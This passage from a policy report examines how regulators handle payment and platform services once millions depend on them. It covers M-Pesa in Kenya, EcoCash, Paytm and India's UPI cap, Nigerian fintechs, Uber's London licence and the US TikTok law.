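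Competitors may matter as well. The researchers note that Safaricom has been most exposed to regulation when rivals pushed for it. Companies such as Airtel stood to gain from interoperability and from agents being free to serve rival services, but borrowers had no comparable ally in 2021.

They got one the following year, when Ruto made the cost of credit a theme of his presidential campaign. Shortly after he took office in September 2022, Safaricom and its partner banks halved Fuliza's daily charges on loans below 1,000 shillings. In August 2026, Safaricom also halved certain charges for merchants who move money out of their M-Pesa tills. Ngugi, in *Safaricom halves M-Pesa merchant fees in CBK-led move*, credits the central bank with leading that change. Safaricom depends on the government's goodwill too, and a price cut is a fairly cheap way to keep it because the business stays intact.

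### The central bank's warning in 2026

On 20 January 2026, Thugge told two parliamentary committees examining the sale to Vodacom that a failure of M-Pesa would "significantly impair the real economy". The central bank now classes M-Pesa as a systemically important payment system. The Central Bank of Kenya's *National Payments System* gives the same label to the network that settles large payments between banks. The central bank owns and runs that network, but M-Pesa belongs to a private company.

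In 2008, M-Pesa's payments were tiny compared with that network's. By 2026, Thugge said, M-Pesa had over 32 million active users, more than half the population, and held about 250 billion shillings of their money in trust at Kenyan banks. "While alternatives exist, none can match M-Pesa's reach, acceptance, and liquidity," he told the committees. One alternative, the banks' own transfer service Pesalink, still relies on M-Pesa for most transfers between individuals, according to TechCabal.

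Measures of M-Pesa's size vary because they count different things. The central bank's figure of 95% is a share of retail payment transactions. The Communications Authority's figure, which appears to be a share of accounts, was 89% in December 2025, down from 98% after six quarters of decline. Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 88.8% and a national total of 54 million accounts. That would give M-Pesa about 48 million accounts, many more than its active users, so some must be idle or second accounts. The share of payments is a better measure of how much would stop in an outage.

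Estimates of the money involved are further apart. Thugge said M-Pesa processed 83.7 trillion shillings in 2025, nearly four times Kenya's gross domestic product (GDP). That comparison can mislead, because the same shilling can change hands many times in a year, while GDP counts only what the country produces. Safaricom's dealers told the committees that M-Pesa handled 98 billion shillings a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year, and the national chamber of commerce said over 25 trillion, as Business Today reported. These gaps are too large for growth to explain. The central bank's total probably includes transfers that the others leave out, such as those between M-Pesa and bank accounts. Whether the total rises or falls can also depend on what is counted. Kajilwa, in *Why banks are slowly winning the turf war against mobile money*, reports that mobile money transactions fell by 30% in 2025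 as people moved away from services that go through agents.

### The draft payments law

On 22 September 2026 the Treasury and the central bank published a draft National Payment System Bill to replace the 2011 Act. The bill would let central bank officers enter a payment company's premises without notice, inspect its records and computers, and question its staff, according to Business Daily. The central bank could also remove top executives if a company broke the law and ran into financial difficulty.

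Suspending or revoking M-Pesa's authorisation under the 2011 Act would hurt tens of millions of people. Replacing a chief executive would leave the service running, so the central bank could threaten that more credibly. But the condition about financial difficulty may limit the use of this power against Safaricom, which is highly profitable.

The proposed capital requirement would make even less difference to Safaricom. Companies that issue electronic money would need at least 250 million shillings, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. M-Pesa earns that in about half a day. The requirement could be a serious barrier for a start-up hoping to compete with M-Pesa.

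Other parts of the bill would help competitors. The central bank could order a provider to connect its service to a rival's, a power it is still seeking 15 years after officials first raised interoperability. It could also make banks and mobile money companies share a customer's data with other licensed firms if the customer agrees. Safaricom's partner banks, unlike independent lenders, can already use M-Pesa records to decide whom to lend to, so this might weaken their hold on digital credit. Under the bill, the central bank "may require" such sharing but does not have to, and later regulations would set the details.

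Two other proposals address problems that the bill's new inspection powers would not solve alone. In April 2026, the central bank and six other regulators sought comment on a draft consumer protection framework that would apply to all licensed financial providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Bank of Kenya opened consultation on financial consumer protection framework* (2026). It could therefore cover the M-Pesa loans that Parliament left out in 2021. CIO Africa reports that a draft financial inclusion strategy for 2025 to 2028 proposes caps on transfer fees and a national system for instant payments between banks and mobile wallets. If that system worked without M-Pesa, it could become the substitute that Kenya lacks, and the central bank could then more credibly threaten a suspension.

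The consultation on the draft payments bill closed on 9 October 2026. The current Act stays in force unless the bill becomes law, according to Polity's *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul* (2026).

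## What happened when other governments restricted payment systems in daily use?

Kenya has never ordered M-Pesa to stop, but Zimbabwe, India and Nigeria have all restricted payment services that millions of people used every day, and most of their orders took effect. In 2020 a Zimbabwean government ban on all mobile money payments collapsed within a day, but the central bank later removed the agents of EcoCash, the country's main mobile money service. India shut down most of Paytm Payments Bank in 2024 while the bank's customers moved to other banks. In the same year Nigeria stopped several payment firms from taking new customers for about five weeks. India's payment network announced a 30% limit on any one app's share of payments in 2020, but the limit has still not taken effect. The network has postponed it twice and will probably postpone it again.

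### Zimbabwe's limits on EcoCash

EcoCash belongs to Econet, Zimbabwe's largest mobile operator. In 2020, EcoCash had almost the whole mobile money market. Banknotes were scarce, so people used it for most everyday purchases. As in Kenya, agents exchanged cash for electronic money. The Conversation's *Zimbabwe's restrictions on mobile money transfers are a blow to financial inclusion* points out that this spared customers the banks' long queues and withdrawal limits.

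Zimbabwe's government blamed mobile money for the rapid fall of the Zimbabwean dollar. On 26 June 2020 its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, announced the immediate suspension of all mobile money payments and of trading on the stock exchange. Daily Maverick (2020) quotes him complaining of "economic sabotage perpetuated by wolves in sheepskin".

The mobile money companies ignored the announcement. EcoCash said that an information ministry official had no authority to ban mobile money, according to Zimpricecheck's *The RBZ suspends cash in and cash out again* (2020). EcoCash answered to the Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe, the central bank, which had not told it of any limits.

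The central bank issued its own, narrower order the next day, which Pindula's *RBZ Reverses Suspension of EcoCash, OneMoney. Imposes New Limits* (2020) reproduces. Agents could no longer take in or pay out cash. Merchants could use their accounts only to receive payments for goods, services and utility bills. Ordinary customers could still pay each other and the shops. The central bank promised that "bona-fide transactions will be processed normally", as ITWeb Africa's *Mobile money, ZSE ‘sabotaging the economy’ says Zim govt* (2020) reported.

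In August the central bank made the ban on agents permanent. The headline of Technext's *Zimbabwe Central Bank Permanently Bans Mobile Money Operators* (2020) overstates this, since EcoCash and its rivals stayed in business. The bank also limited each customer to 5,000 Zimbabwean dollars a day, then worth about US$60 at the official rate. This time Econet complied. On 26 August it restricted the size and range of payments, according to TechCentral's *Zimbabwe forces Econet to curb mobile money transactions* (2020).

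The narrower order lasted because it kept shop payments running, but it was still harsh. A street trader without a bank account could no longer load the day's takings onto a phone at the corner shop. A villager who received money from a relative in town could spend it by phone but could not withdraw it as cash from an agent. Commsrisk's *Zimbabwe Chokes Mobile Money; Poor Suffer Most* argues that the order mainly hurt people without bank accounts, who had no alternative. A government can therefore restrict an embedded system that has no good substitute if it is willing to accept the harm to users.

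It is harder to say whether the restriction achieved its purpose. The central bank said that mobile money, especially the exchange of cash through agents, was feeding illegal currency trading, money laundering and fraud. The official exchange rate steadied in the following months, but the central bank had started auctioning foreign currency three days before the government's ban, and the auctions may have done more to steady the rate.

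### The end of Paytm Payments Bank

Indians make most of their digital payments over the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a shared network run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) that moves money between bank accounts. Customers can choose among more than 50 apps, which send payment instructions but do not hold the money. Someone who changes apps keeps the same bank account and can pay the same people. UPI worked across banks from the start, whereas Kenya did not connect its mobile money networks until 2018.

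One97 Communications ran Paytm, the third-largest UPI app. Paytm Payments Bank was a separate company, 49% owned by One97 and 51% by One97's founder, Vijay Shekhar Sharma. It could take deposits of up to 200,000 rupees (about $2,400) per customer but could not lend. It held the money in customers' Paytm wallets, which are prepaid balances for small purchases, and connected the app to UPI.

Estimates of the bank's reach depend on whether they include dormant accounts. ARY News' *What happened to Paytm Payments Bank?* (2024), a Reuters explainer, gives the investment bank Macquarie's figure of 330 million wallets. An analyst cited in Outlook Business' *Money Laundering Concerns And KYC Non-Compliance Led To Ban On Paytm Bank* counted about 350 million but thought 310 million were dormant. By that estimate, around 40 million were in use, still more than M-Pesa has in Kenya.

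India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), first issued a milder order in March 2022, telling Paytm Payments Bank to stop taking new customers and hire outside auditors. Unnamed sources told Outlook Business that the bank had hundreds of thousands of accounts without proper identity checks, and that thousands of tax numbers had each been used to open several accounts. Almost two years later, the auditors were still finding violations.

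On 31 January 2024 the Reserve Bank of India issued a much tougher order, *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under Section 35A*. It barred Paytm Payments Bank from accepting deposits or wallet top-ups and from providing transfers or UPI service after 29 February. Customers could still withdraw or spend their existing balances, so they had no need to rush to take their money out. Shares in Paytm's parent company, One97, fell 40% in two days.

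RBI's only concession was to extend the deadline. On 16 February it moved the date to 15 March because customers and merchants might need "a little more time" to make other arrangements. To keep the app running without the bank, RBI then asked NPCI to consider letting the app connect to UPI through four or five other banks that could handle the volume. The app would not be allowed to add users until all the existing ones had moved.

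On 6 March the central bank's governor, Shaktikanta Das, ruled out another extension. He said 80–85% of Paytm wallet users had already linked their wallets to other banks, according to The Week's *Paytm wallet users not to face disruption* (2024). NPCI approved the new arrangement on 14 March, a day before the deadline. It named four banks to take over and redirected payment addresses ending in "@paytm" to one of them, YES Bank, so that users and shops could carry on as before (NPCI, 2024).

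Customers left the bank much faster than they left the app. *Paytm Payments Bank's Wallet Business Declining Rapidly Amidst Restrictions* (Outlook Business, 2024) reports that purchases from Paytm wallets fell from 247 million in December 2023 to 66 million in March 2024. UPI payments through the app fell from 1.56 billion in January to about 1.2 billion in March. Kawale's *Paytm Still Playing Catch-Up On Share* reports that the app's UPI payments had nearly recovered by October 2025, but its share had fallen from 12.86% to 7.36% because UPI as a whole had grown by 70%.

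The order stayed in force, and on 24 April 2026 the central bank cancelled the bank's licence, saying that the bank had enough money to repay every depositor (RBI, 2026). In July the Delhi High Court ordered the bank wound up, according to RBI's *Winding up of Paytm Payments Bank Limited* (2026). By then the bank had accepted no new deposits for two years, so closing it disrupted far fewer people than it would have in 2024.

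The central bank could be this firm because it could stop the company holding the money without stopping the app that people paid with. It could not have done this with M-Pesa, because Safaricom runs the phone menu, the accounts and the network between them. The action did weaken competition. Between February and April 2024, the share of PhonePe, the largest UPI app, rose from 47.3% to 48.8%, and that of Google Pay, the second largest, rose from 36.7% to 37.8%, according to Business Standard (2024). Both were already far above the limit NPCI had set.

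### The 30% cap on UPI apps

NPCI had announced that limit in November 2020, in *UPI balances consumer experience with growth outlook with a 30% volume cap*. No app from an outside provider may carry more than 30% of UPI payments, counted by number over the previous three months. NPCI wanted to reduce the risk of relying on one or two companies as the network grew. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply.

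NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) explains how the cap would work. An app gets a warning when its share reaches 25% and another above 27%, when it must show what it is doing to comply. Above 30%, it must stop signing up new customers. NPCI can grant an exemption of up to six months, during which the app may accept up to half of its usual sign-ups. Existing customers can keep paying throughout. The cap therefore freezes an app's growth, and its share falls only as other apps grow faster.

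Even this milder restriction has not taken effect for the two leading apps. In its 2022 *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI*, NPCI moved the deadline to the end of 2024, citing UPI's "present usage and future potential". It later moved the deadline again, to 31 December 2026, according to Entrackr's *NPCI lifts limit for WhatsApp Pay, extends UPI cap by 2 years*.

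A third postponement now looks likely. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (30 November 2026) cites people aware of the matter who expect one, probably for less than two years, though NPCI had not yet decided. One of them did not rule out a higher cap. In October 2026, PhonePe handled 45.1% of UPI payments and Google Pay handled 31.9%.

NPCI's difficulty is partly that merchants in India pay no fee on UPI payments, so a small app earns little from each new customer. NPCI had hoped the fee would return and give smaller apps money to attract users. Without it, rivals may be too weak to take on the users an app has to turn away.

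PhonePe's founders dispute the need for a cap. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million have yet to join, so newcomers have plenty of room. Its technology chief, Rahul Chari, calls systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because customers can replace one app with another. But if Chari is right, a freeze would do little harm to the new customers PhonePe turned away. Nobody has tested his claim at PhonePe's scale. If PhonePe failed overnight, other apps would have to take on nearly half of all UPI payments. Paytm had only about 13%, and its customers had six weeks' notice.

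Even without the cap in force, the combined share of the two leaders, PhonePe and Google Pay, fell from 85.1% in October 2024 to 77% in October 2026. Google Pay could soon drop below 30% without being forced to, but PhonePe lost only 2.6 percentage points in those two years and at that pace would need more than eleven years to comply.

A freeze could work much faster. If it held the number of PhonePe payments steady while UPI as a whole grew as quickly as it did between January 2024 and October 2025, PhonePe's share would fall to 30% in about 16 months. It would probably take longer in practice, since PhonePe's existing customers would keep making more payments each year.

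NPCI did enforce a limit on a newer service, WhatsApp Pay, which it allowed onto UPI with a maximum number of users. It raised that limit to 100 million in November 2022 and removed it only when it extended the larger apps' deadline to 2026. WhatsApp Pay was then only the eleventh-largest UPI app. The limit didn't disrupt anyone's existing payments, but it held back a potential competitor to the companies that the 30% cap was meant to restrain.

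### Nigeria's pause and Somalia's late licences

In late April 2024 the Central Bank of Nigeria told several financial technology firms, including OPay, Moniepoint, PalmPay and Kuda, to stop opening accounts for new customers. These firms had grown quickly in early 2023, when a badly managed replacement of the country's banknotes left people short of cash. OPay alone had tens of millions of users. Officials worried that weak identity checks were letting people use the accounts for illegal currency trading and fraud.

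Existing customers could still pay, receive and withdraw money. People who wanted a new account could go to an ordinary bank or wait. The central bank lifted the pause in early June, and the firms resumed sign-ups with stricter identity checks.

Such an order is easy to keep in place because it takes nothing away from existing users. It still gives a regulator some leverage, since a young company needs new customers to justify its investors' money. The pause did no obvious lasting damage to Kuda, which obtained a national banking licence in January 2026, according to L'Afrique des Idées' *Africa’s mobile money revolution has outgrown its rules*.

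Nigeria's experience looks better than India's first attempt to discipline Paytm Payments Bank, a freeze on new customers that lasted almost two years without getting the bank to comply. A company with many existing customers may prefer slower growth to an expensive clean-up, at least until it believes the regulator will do something worse.

Somalia's central bank had much less leverage. Phone companies built mobile money services there after decades of civil war, when the state had little capacity to supervise them. In 2018 the World Bank estimated that about 73% of Somalis over 16 used mobile money. The central bank issued its first mobile money licence to Hormuud Telecom in February 2021, roughly ten years after Hormuud launched its service. The licence gave the central bank a formal basis for supervision, but revoking it would have cut off payments for much of the country.

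L'Afrique des Idées argues that no African regulator has a way to transfer customers' accounts to another provider if a mobile money company fails, so regulators can only revoke the company's licence. This slightly overstates the problem in Kenya, where the central bank can take over a failed provider and refund its customers. Unlike Paytm's users, though, those customers would not get a working account with another provider.

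### Sorting the cases

The orders fall into three types. A stop ends some or all of a service, a cap limits its size or use, and a freeze on growth stops it from taking new customers. Somalia is not in the table because it licensed its payment services without restricting them.

| Order | Type | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe's government ban, June 2020 | Stop | Poor | Replaced within a day |
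| Zimbabwe's central bank limits, June and August 2020 | Partial stop, later with a cap on spending | Poor, especially for people without bank accounts | EcoCash complied |
| Paytm Payments Bank, March 2022 | Freeze on growth | Good | In force, but violations continued |
| Paytm Payments Bank, January 2024 | Stop | Good | Held after a two-week extension |
| India's 30% cap | Cap, enforced by a freeze | Good | Postponed twice |
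| Nigeria's pause, April 2024 | Freeze on growth | Fair | Held, then lifted after about five weeks |

Substitutes seem to explain much of the difference in outcome between the two attempts to stop a service completely. Paytm's customers had other banks to move to, and the central bank spent six weeks helping them do so. Zimbabwe's government gave people no notice, and they had no alternative to EcoCash. But the official who announced Zimbabwe's ban probably had no power to impose it, so it might have failed even if EcoCash had had a rival.

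The 30% cap has still not taken effect six years after NPCI announced it, even though UPI customers can change apps very easily, so good substitutes don't always make a restriction possible. One reason may be that PhonePe and Google Pay had broken no rule except the cap itself, while the RBI had auditors' reports against Paytm Payments Bank. NPCI also wants UPI to keep growing, and the two leading apps bring in many of its new users.

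The type of order also matters, mainly because it affects how much resistance a regulator meets. The freezes in India and Nigeria were easy to impose because existing customers lost nothing. For the same reason, they put less pressure on a company that could keep operating with the customers it had.

Six orders in three countries are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Three of the six concern the same Indian network, and the countries differ in how much hardship their governments will tolerate. The sample also leaves out cases where a regulator privately decided not to restrict a popular service, because those produced no order to study. The cases do show that a government can stop a payment service used by tens of millions of people, since India did so. They don't show that the same approach would work against a service as dominant as M-Pesa, because EcoCash is the only comparable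 service among them, and Zimbabwe's central bank left EcoCash's basic payment service running.

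## Which powers do regulators lose as use spreads, and which do they keep?

Regulators mostly lose the power to stop a service. As more people depend on it, the company has less reason to believe a threat of suspension, and users, ministries, courts and legislators may all resist a suspension. The company also comes to know far more about the service than the regulator. Regulators keep the powers that leave the service running. They can still demand data, impose fines, set conditions on expansion and offer a shorter or stricter licence when the old one expires. They can sometimes also act through the app stores, banks and other intermediaries that the company needs.

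### When is a threat to suspend believable?

A company has reason to believe a threat if the regulator would do more good than harm by carrying it out. As a rough test, a threat of suspension is believable when:

expected harm avoided > users × daily loss per user × days × share of users unable to switch

Suppose a payment service has a security flaw, and suspending it for 30 days to fix the flaw would prevent an expected $100 million of harm. Each user who can't switch to another service loses $1 a day during the suspension. These numbers are invented.

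| Users | Share unable to switch | Cost of the suspension | Is the threat believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | $15 million | Yes |
| 30 million | 90% | $810 million | No |
| 30 million | 10% | $90 million | Yes, narrowly |

The last two services are the same size, but most users of one can switch to a substitute, which makes the threat believable again. For a service with 30 million users, the threat stops being believable once more than about 11% of them cannot switch.

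A regulator can also shorten the suspension. If 90% of the 30 million users can't switch, each day costs $27 million, so a three-day suspension would be worth it if engineers could fix the flaw that fast. Advance notice also helps by giving people time to switch, as Paytm's customers did in 2024.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the harm is fixed. If every user runs the same risk, the harm grows with the number of users. A flaw that exposes one million people to $100 million of expected harm would expose 30 million people to $3 billion, and a suspension costing $810 million would be well worth it. The number of users then cancels out, and the comparison turns on how much each user depends on the service, so a popular service is not necessarily too costly to suspend.

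The model also assumes that officials care equally about a dollar of harm and a dollar of disruption. In practice the disruption is certain and immediate, and everyone knows who caused it, while the harm may never happen. Officials may therefore avoid a suspension that the model would justify. But a regulator that supervises many companies might suspend one at a net loss so that the others take the regulator seriously.

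The daily loss probably won't stay at $1, since a family may manage without its money for three days but not for a month. The suspended company also loses income, so it may fix the flaw well before the 30 days end. The model also leaves out legal authority and votes, and the cases of Uber and TikTok suggest that votes may matter more than users' actual losses.

### How users, governments and courts protect a service

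Most users would lose too little from a ban to campaign against it on their own, but a company with an app can organise them within hours. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase for going into a business where changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Their examples include Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy sports company DraftKings. Such companies may start in a legal grey area, try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators react, and then ask their users for political support. Safaricom, by contrast, went to Kenya's central bank before it launched M-Pesa.

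In a 2016 draft of the article, Barry and Pollman describe what happened when Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating in the state. Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and within a few days hundreds had emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. Several weeks later the state granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

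In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, though the city paused new licences for ride-hailing cars in 2018. Passengers could still have taken taxis, so officials were probably responding to the complaints more than to any serious hardship. Uber's drivers had more to lose, and the company featured them in its advertisements.

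Few companies can do this. Barry and Pollman think it takes a service that can grow quickly, deals with its users often, and appeals both to affluent people and to people whose need for it attracts sympathy. Knowing where users live also helps, because legislators pay more attention to their own constituents. A company with patient investors can buy some of this support. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was effectively paying people to ride.

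A government that uses the service itself gives the company allies inside the state, which is one source of Safaricom's structural power in Kenya. Courts and legislators also tend to protect arrangements that people already rely on. A company that appeals against a ban can often keep operating until the case ends. Legislators may write an exemption that fits one company. New Jersey, for example, let carmakers sell directly to customers only if they made zero-emission vehicles and had held a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. Such grandfathering makes the existing company's business legal and keeps out newcomers that might have become substitutes. Officials can also leave a law in place and stop enforcing it. Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce a law is as good as a repeal for the company.

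The company knows more than its regulators simply because its service is so large. Inspectors can check a small service by hand, but a large one has too many transactions and too much software for them to follow, so they depend on the company's own account of what went wrong. According to FDD (2026), an American national security think tank, earlier efforts to audit TikTok for security flaws stalled because the app had so much code.

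### Powers that leave the service running

Wide use also gives the regulator more data to learn from, as Kenya's central bank found when it analysed M-Pesa accounts. This partly offsets the company's advantage if the regulator has a right to the data and employs staff who can analyse it.

Regulators keep the power to fine a company because its users don't lose their service when it pays. But a fixed fine matters less as the company's income grows. In Paris, Uber paid its drivers' fines and kept running a service that French law had made illegal. Barry and Pollman expect a company to treat a low enough fine as a cost of doing business, and they think the risk of prison for executives is a much better deterrent. In some US states, running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony, which has made mobile payment companies more cautious.

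A regulator can also restrict a company's expansion, as regulators in Nigeria and India did by freezing new customer sign-ups. A freeze has little effect once the company has signed up nearly everyone. Requiring approval for new products may then work better, because even a dominant company usually wants to add services.

Licence renewal puts the burden on the company instead of the regulator. To suspend a company before its licence expires, a regulator must start a case and justify the disruption. When the licence expires, the company must apply and show that it still qualifies, and shorter licences make it do this more often.

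Regulators' power over intermediaries is most useful when a company is abroad or uncooperative. App stores, banks and web hosts have many other customers and little reason to break the law for one of them. Google's rule on Kenyan loan apps is one example. But cutting a company off from its intermediaries can hurt users as much as a direct ban would, so this power makes a restriction easier to enforce but no more popular.

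### Uber's licence in London

Transport for London (TfL) licenses the companies that take bookings for private hire cars in the city. It has twice refused to renew Uber's licence, but Uber has never had to stop operating.

| Date | Decision | Length of licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | TfL grants a licence | 5 years |
| September 2017 | TfL refuses to renew | None |
| June 2018 | Court grants a licence on appeal | 15 months |
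| September 2019 | TfL grants a licence | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses to renew | None |
| September 2020 | Court grants a licence on appeal | 18 months |
| March 2022 | TfL grants a licence | 30 months |
| September 2024 | TfL grants a licence | 30 months |

Engadget reports that in 2017 TfL objected to how Uber reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. TfL was also concerned about Greyball, software that helped drivers avoid officials by showing the officials cars that did not exist, though Uber said it had never used the software in Britain.

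Uber kept operating while it appealed. By the hearing, it had accepted that the refusal was justified but argued that it had since reformed. TfL no longer opposed a licence but tested Uber's evidence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge to grant of 15-month licence*. The court granted a 15-month licence instead of the usual five-year one and ordered Uber to pay TfL's costs, according to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented TfL. Uber had to report on its compliance twice a year, appoint three non-executive directors and give a month's notice of major changes to its business. A TfL spokesperson told DIGIT that the short licence would let TfL monitor Uber closely and act quickly if standards slipped.

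The conditions didn't prevent a serious failure. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people used other drivers' Uber accounts to carry passengers on 14,788 trips, according to the judgment of Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020). They had put their own photographs on the accounts, so a passenger who checked the app would have seen a photograph of the person driving.

Uber reported the first case in November 2018 on a form that did not mention fraud. It thought a software fix had solved the problem. By late April 2019 it knew something was still wrong, but its May update to TfL gave the impression that the fault was fixed. Uber's regional manager later admitted in court that this impression was wrong. Its engineers had also thought the fault affected only one version of the app, so their first audit missed 13 drivers. TfL was relying on Uber, which did not yet understand the fault, and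 could hardly have found it alone.

TfL hired Cognizant, a technology consultancy, which found that Uber's system for managing software changes was below the standard TfL should expect. TfL then refused the licence again. Uber tightened its testing, and PA Consulting, a second consultancy working for TfL, confirmed that Uber had dealt with the major gaps. In September 2020 the court granted Uber an 18-month licence with 21 requirements, as JURIST's *Uber wins court challenge to continue operating in London* (2020) reports.

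The court had to decide whether Uber was fit to hold a licence at the time of the hearing, ten months after TfL's refusal. That test gives a company a strong reason to reform before the hearing, but it also lets the company put off reform until a regulator refuses it a licence. Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, point out that Uber committed many breaches while on a probationary licence and still received another licence. They are barristers who represented London's taxi drivers in the case, but Uber did not seriously dispute TfL's account of the breaches.

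Pressure from Transport for London (TfL) seems to have changed Uber. In its *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019), TfL credited its first refusal to license Uber with improving the company's culture and governance. TfL has an interest in saying so, but the chair of Uber's London board also conceded in court that some improvements were reactions to the regulator. Breaches of the rules fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020, though the pandemic may explain part of that fall, since Londoners were making far fewer trips by then.

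In 2022 TfL granted Uber a longer licence without a court case (Fox, 2022, *Uber ‘delighted’ to be granted two-and-a-half-year licence for London*). The current licence runs until March 2027 (TaxiPoint, 2024, *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027*).

Londoners could also use black cabs or rivals such as Bolt and Addison Lee, so under the simple model a threat to suspend Uber would have been fairly credible. But TfL never had to carry out a suspension. Uber could operate during its appeals, so TfL could refuse it a licence without interrupting service, and nobody knows how the public would have reacted if Uber had lost.

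### The TikTok law

The Supreme Court upheld the US law on TikTok, but the government then declined to enforce it for a year. Lawmakers worried that ByteDance, the video app's Chinese parent company, might let China's government collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. In 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, and courts blocked his separate order restricting the app, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026).

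In 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law requiring app stores and internet hosting companies to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law that month. TikTok disappeared from US app stores for 26 days, according to *TikTok on the Clock*, a piece on the University of Miami Law Review's website. People who already had the app could use it for nearly all of that time, so its removal mainly stopped new users from joining.

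When Trump returned to office, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, as The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok’s Journey to the West* recounts. He extended the delay several times, finally to 22 January 2026.

Trump, who had tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020, was now keeping the app available. He credited it for his appeal to young voters, according to a news report on LexisNexis, and PolitiFact tracks saving the app as one of his 2024 campaign promises. More than 200 million Americans used TikTok by January 2026, according to Huamani (2026), and the Congressional Research Service puts daily users at 82 million. Trump had other reasons for delay. He argued that the law interfered with his responsibility for national security, and he was negotiating a deal with China.

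Users' losses explain much less. Some people earned a living on TikTok, but most would have lost only entertainment that Instagram and YouTube also offered. Under the simple model, the threat of a ban should have been believable if Congress was right about the danger. But enforcement depended on one official, who had promised voters to keep TikTok available.

In September 2025 Trump issued an order that treated a planned joint venture as a sale that satisfied the law, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. The deal valued the US business at about $14 billion, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports. The deal closed in January 2026. American investors own a majority of the new company, and ByteDance and its affiliates own 19.9%. The joint venture is responsible for US data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm that chooses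 what people see. It licenses that algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, and the software company Oracle audits its compliance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

It is debatable whether this satisfies the law. FDD notes that the law bars US companies from cooperating with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says outsiders can't tell from the published terms whether the venture complies, and ByteDance still runs its advertising. In May, Senator Markey (2026) complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards in four months. He had criticised the law as rushed, so he was not simply a supporter asking for stricter enforcement.

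ByteDance gave up majority ownership of the US business, which it probably would not have done without the threat of a ban. But in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, Gordon (2026) finds the outcome a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Each postponement of the ban gave the company less reason to make further concessions.

The government has since lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices. The Justice Department decided in July 2026 that the ban no longer applied, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it's no longer illegal to download TikTok on federal devices*. The White House ended it in August because of the app's new ownership, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026). The ban had kept federal agencies from coming to depend on TikTok. If they now start using it to reach the public,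 any future restriction will disrupt their work too.

### Is popularity evidence that the rule was wrong?

Mass adoption may help correct bad law. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an article in a University of Chicago law journal, presents companies such as Uber as overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. If millions of people choose a service that the rules forbid, lawmakers learn something they might never have heard in a public consultation.

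Taxi licensing supports this view. New York increased its taxi licences from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, and Uber then added almost 12,000 cars in four years. The limit was worth a lot to existing licence owners, but each passenger lost only a little, so passengers had no strong reason to organise until Uber organised them. Barry and Pollman accept that popular support is generally a good sign that a change in the law is an improvement.

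They also describe cases where it is a poor guide. A town might relax its limits on water pollution if the river carries the waste to other cities. People may also support a change because they don't know what they are giving up. Uber's passengers in London knew that the cars were cheap and arrived quickly, but they couldn't tell when a driver had borrowed an account or had no valid insurance. Congress worried partly about TikTok's danger to the country as a whole, including people who had never used the app.

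A service's popularity doesn't show which rule is wrong, either. While Uber was challenging the limits on taxis, it often also pushed for lower insurance requirements and less rigorous background checks. Someone who signed its petition because they wanted more cars may not have wanted those changes. Uber also decides what its users hear. New Yorkers who pressed the "de Blasio" button were reacting to Uber's own prediction of what the mayor's plan would do.

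Trump's election is better evidence of what voters wanted than a petition, since he won after promising to save TikTok. But voters were also deciding on many other issues, and the Congress they elected never repealed the law. A repeal would have required Congress to vote publicly on whether the danger was real and which safeguards to keep. Heavy use is a good reason to debate those questions, especially for rules that mainly protect existing businesses, but a much weaker reason to drop checks on risks that users can't see.

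## Which safety rules imposed after mass adoption worked, and which failed?

Governments have successfully imposed safety rules on products that millions of people already used, but most of these efforts took about a decade or longer. US regulators removed ineffective drugs from the market, took nearly all the lead out of petrol, and made large banks hold far more capital against losses. New York City ended most short-term lets soon after it began enforcing a registration law, though illegal lets had been common for years. Two other American efforts went badly. A 1976 law let about 62,000 chemicals stay in use unless the regulator could show that they were dangerous, and shops sell thousands of e-cigarettes that the government has never authorised.

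### Drugs approved without proof that they worked

From 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it in the US, but they usually didn't have to show that it was effective. In October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world, Congress passed a law requiring controlled trials to show that a drug worked. The law also required the FDA to apply that standard to drugs it had already approved, about 4,000 of which were still on sale.

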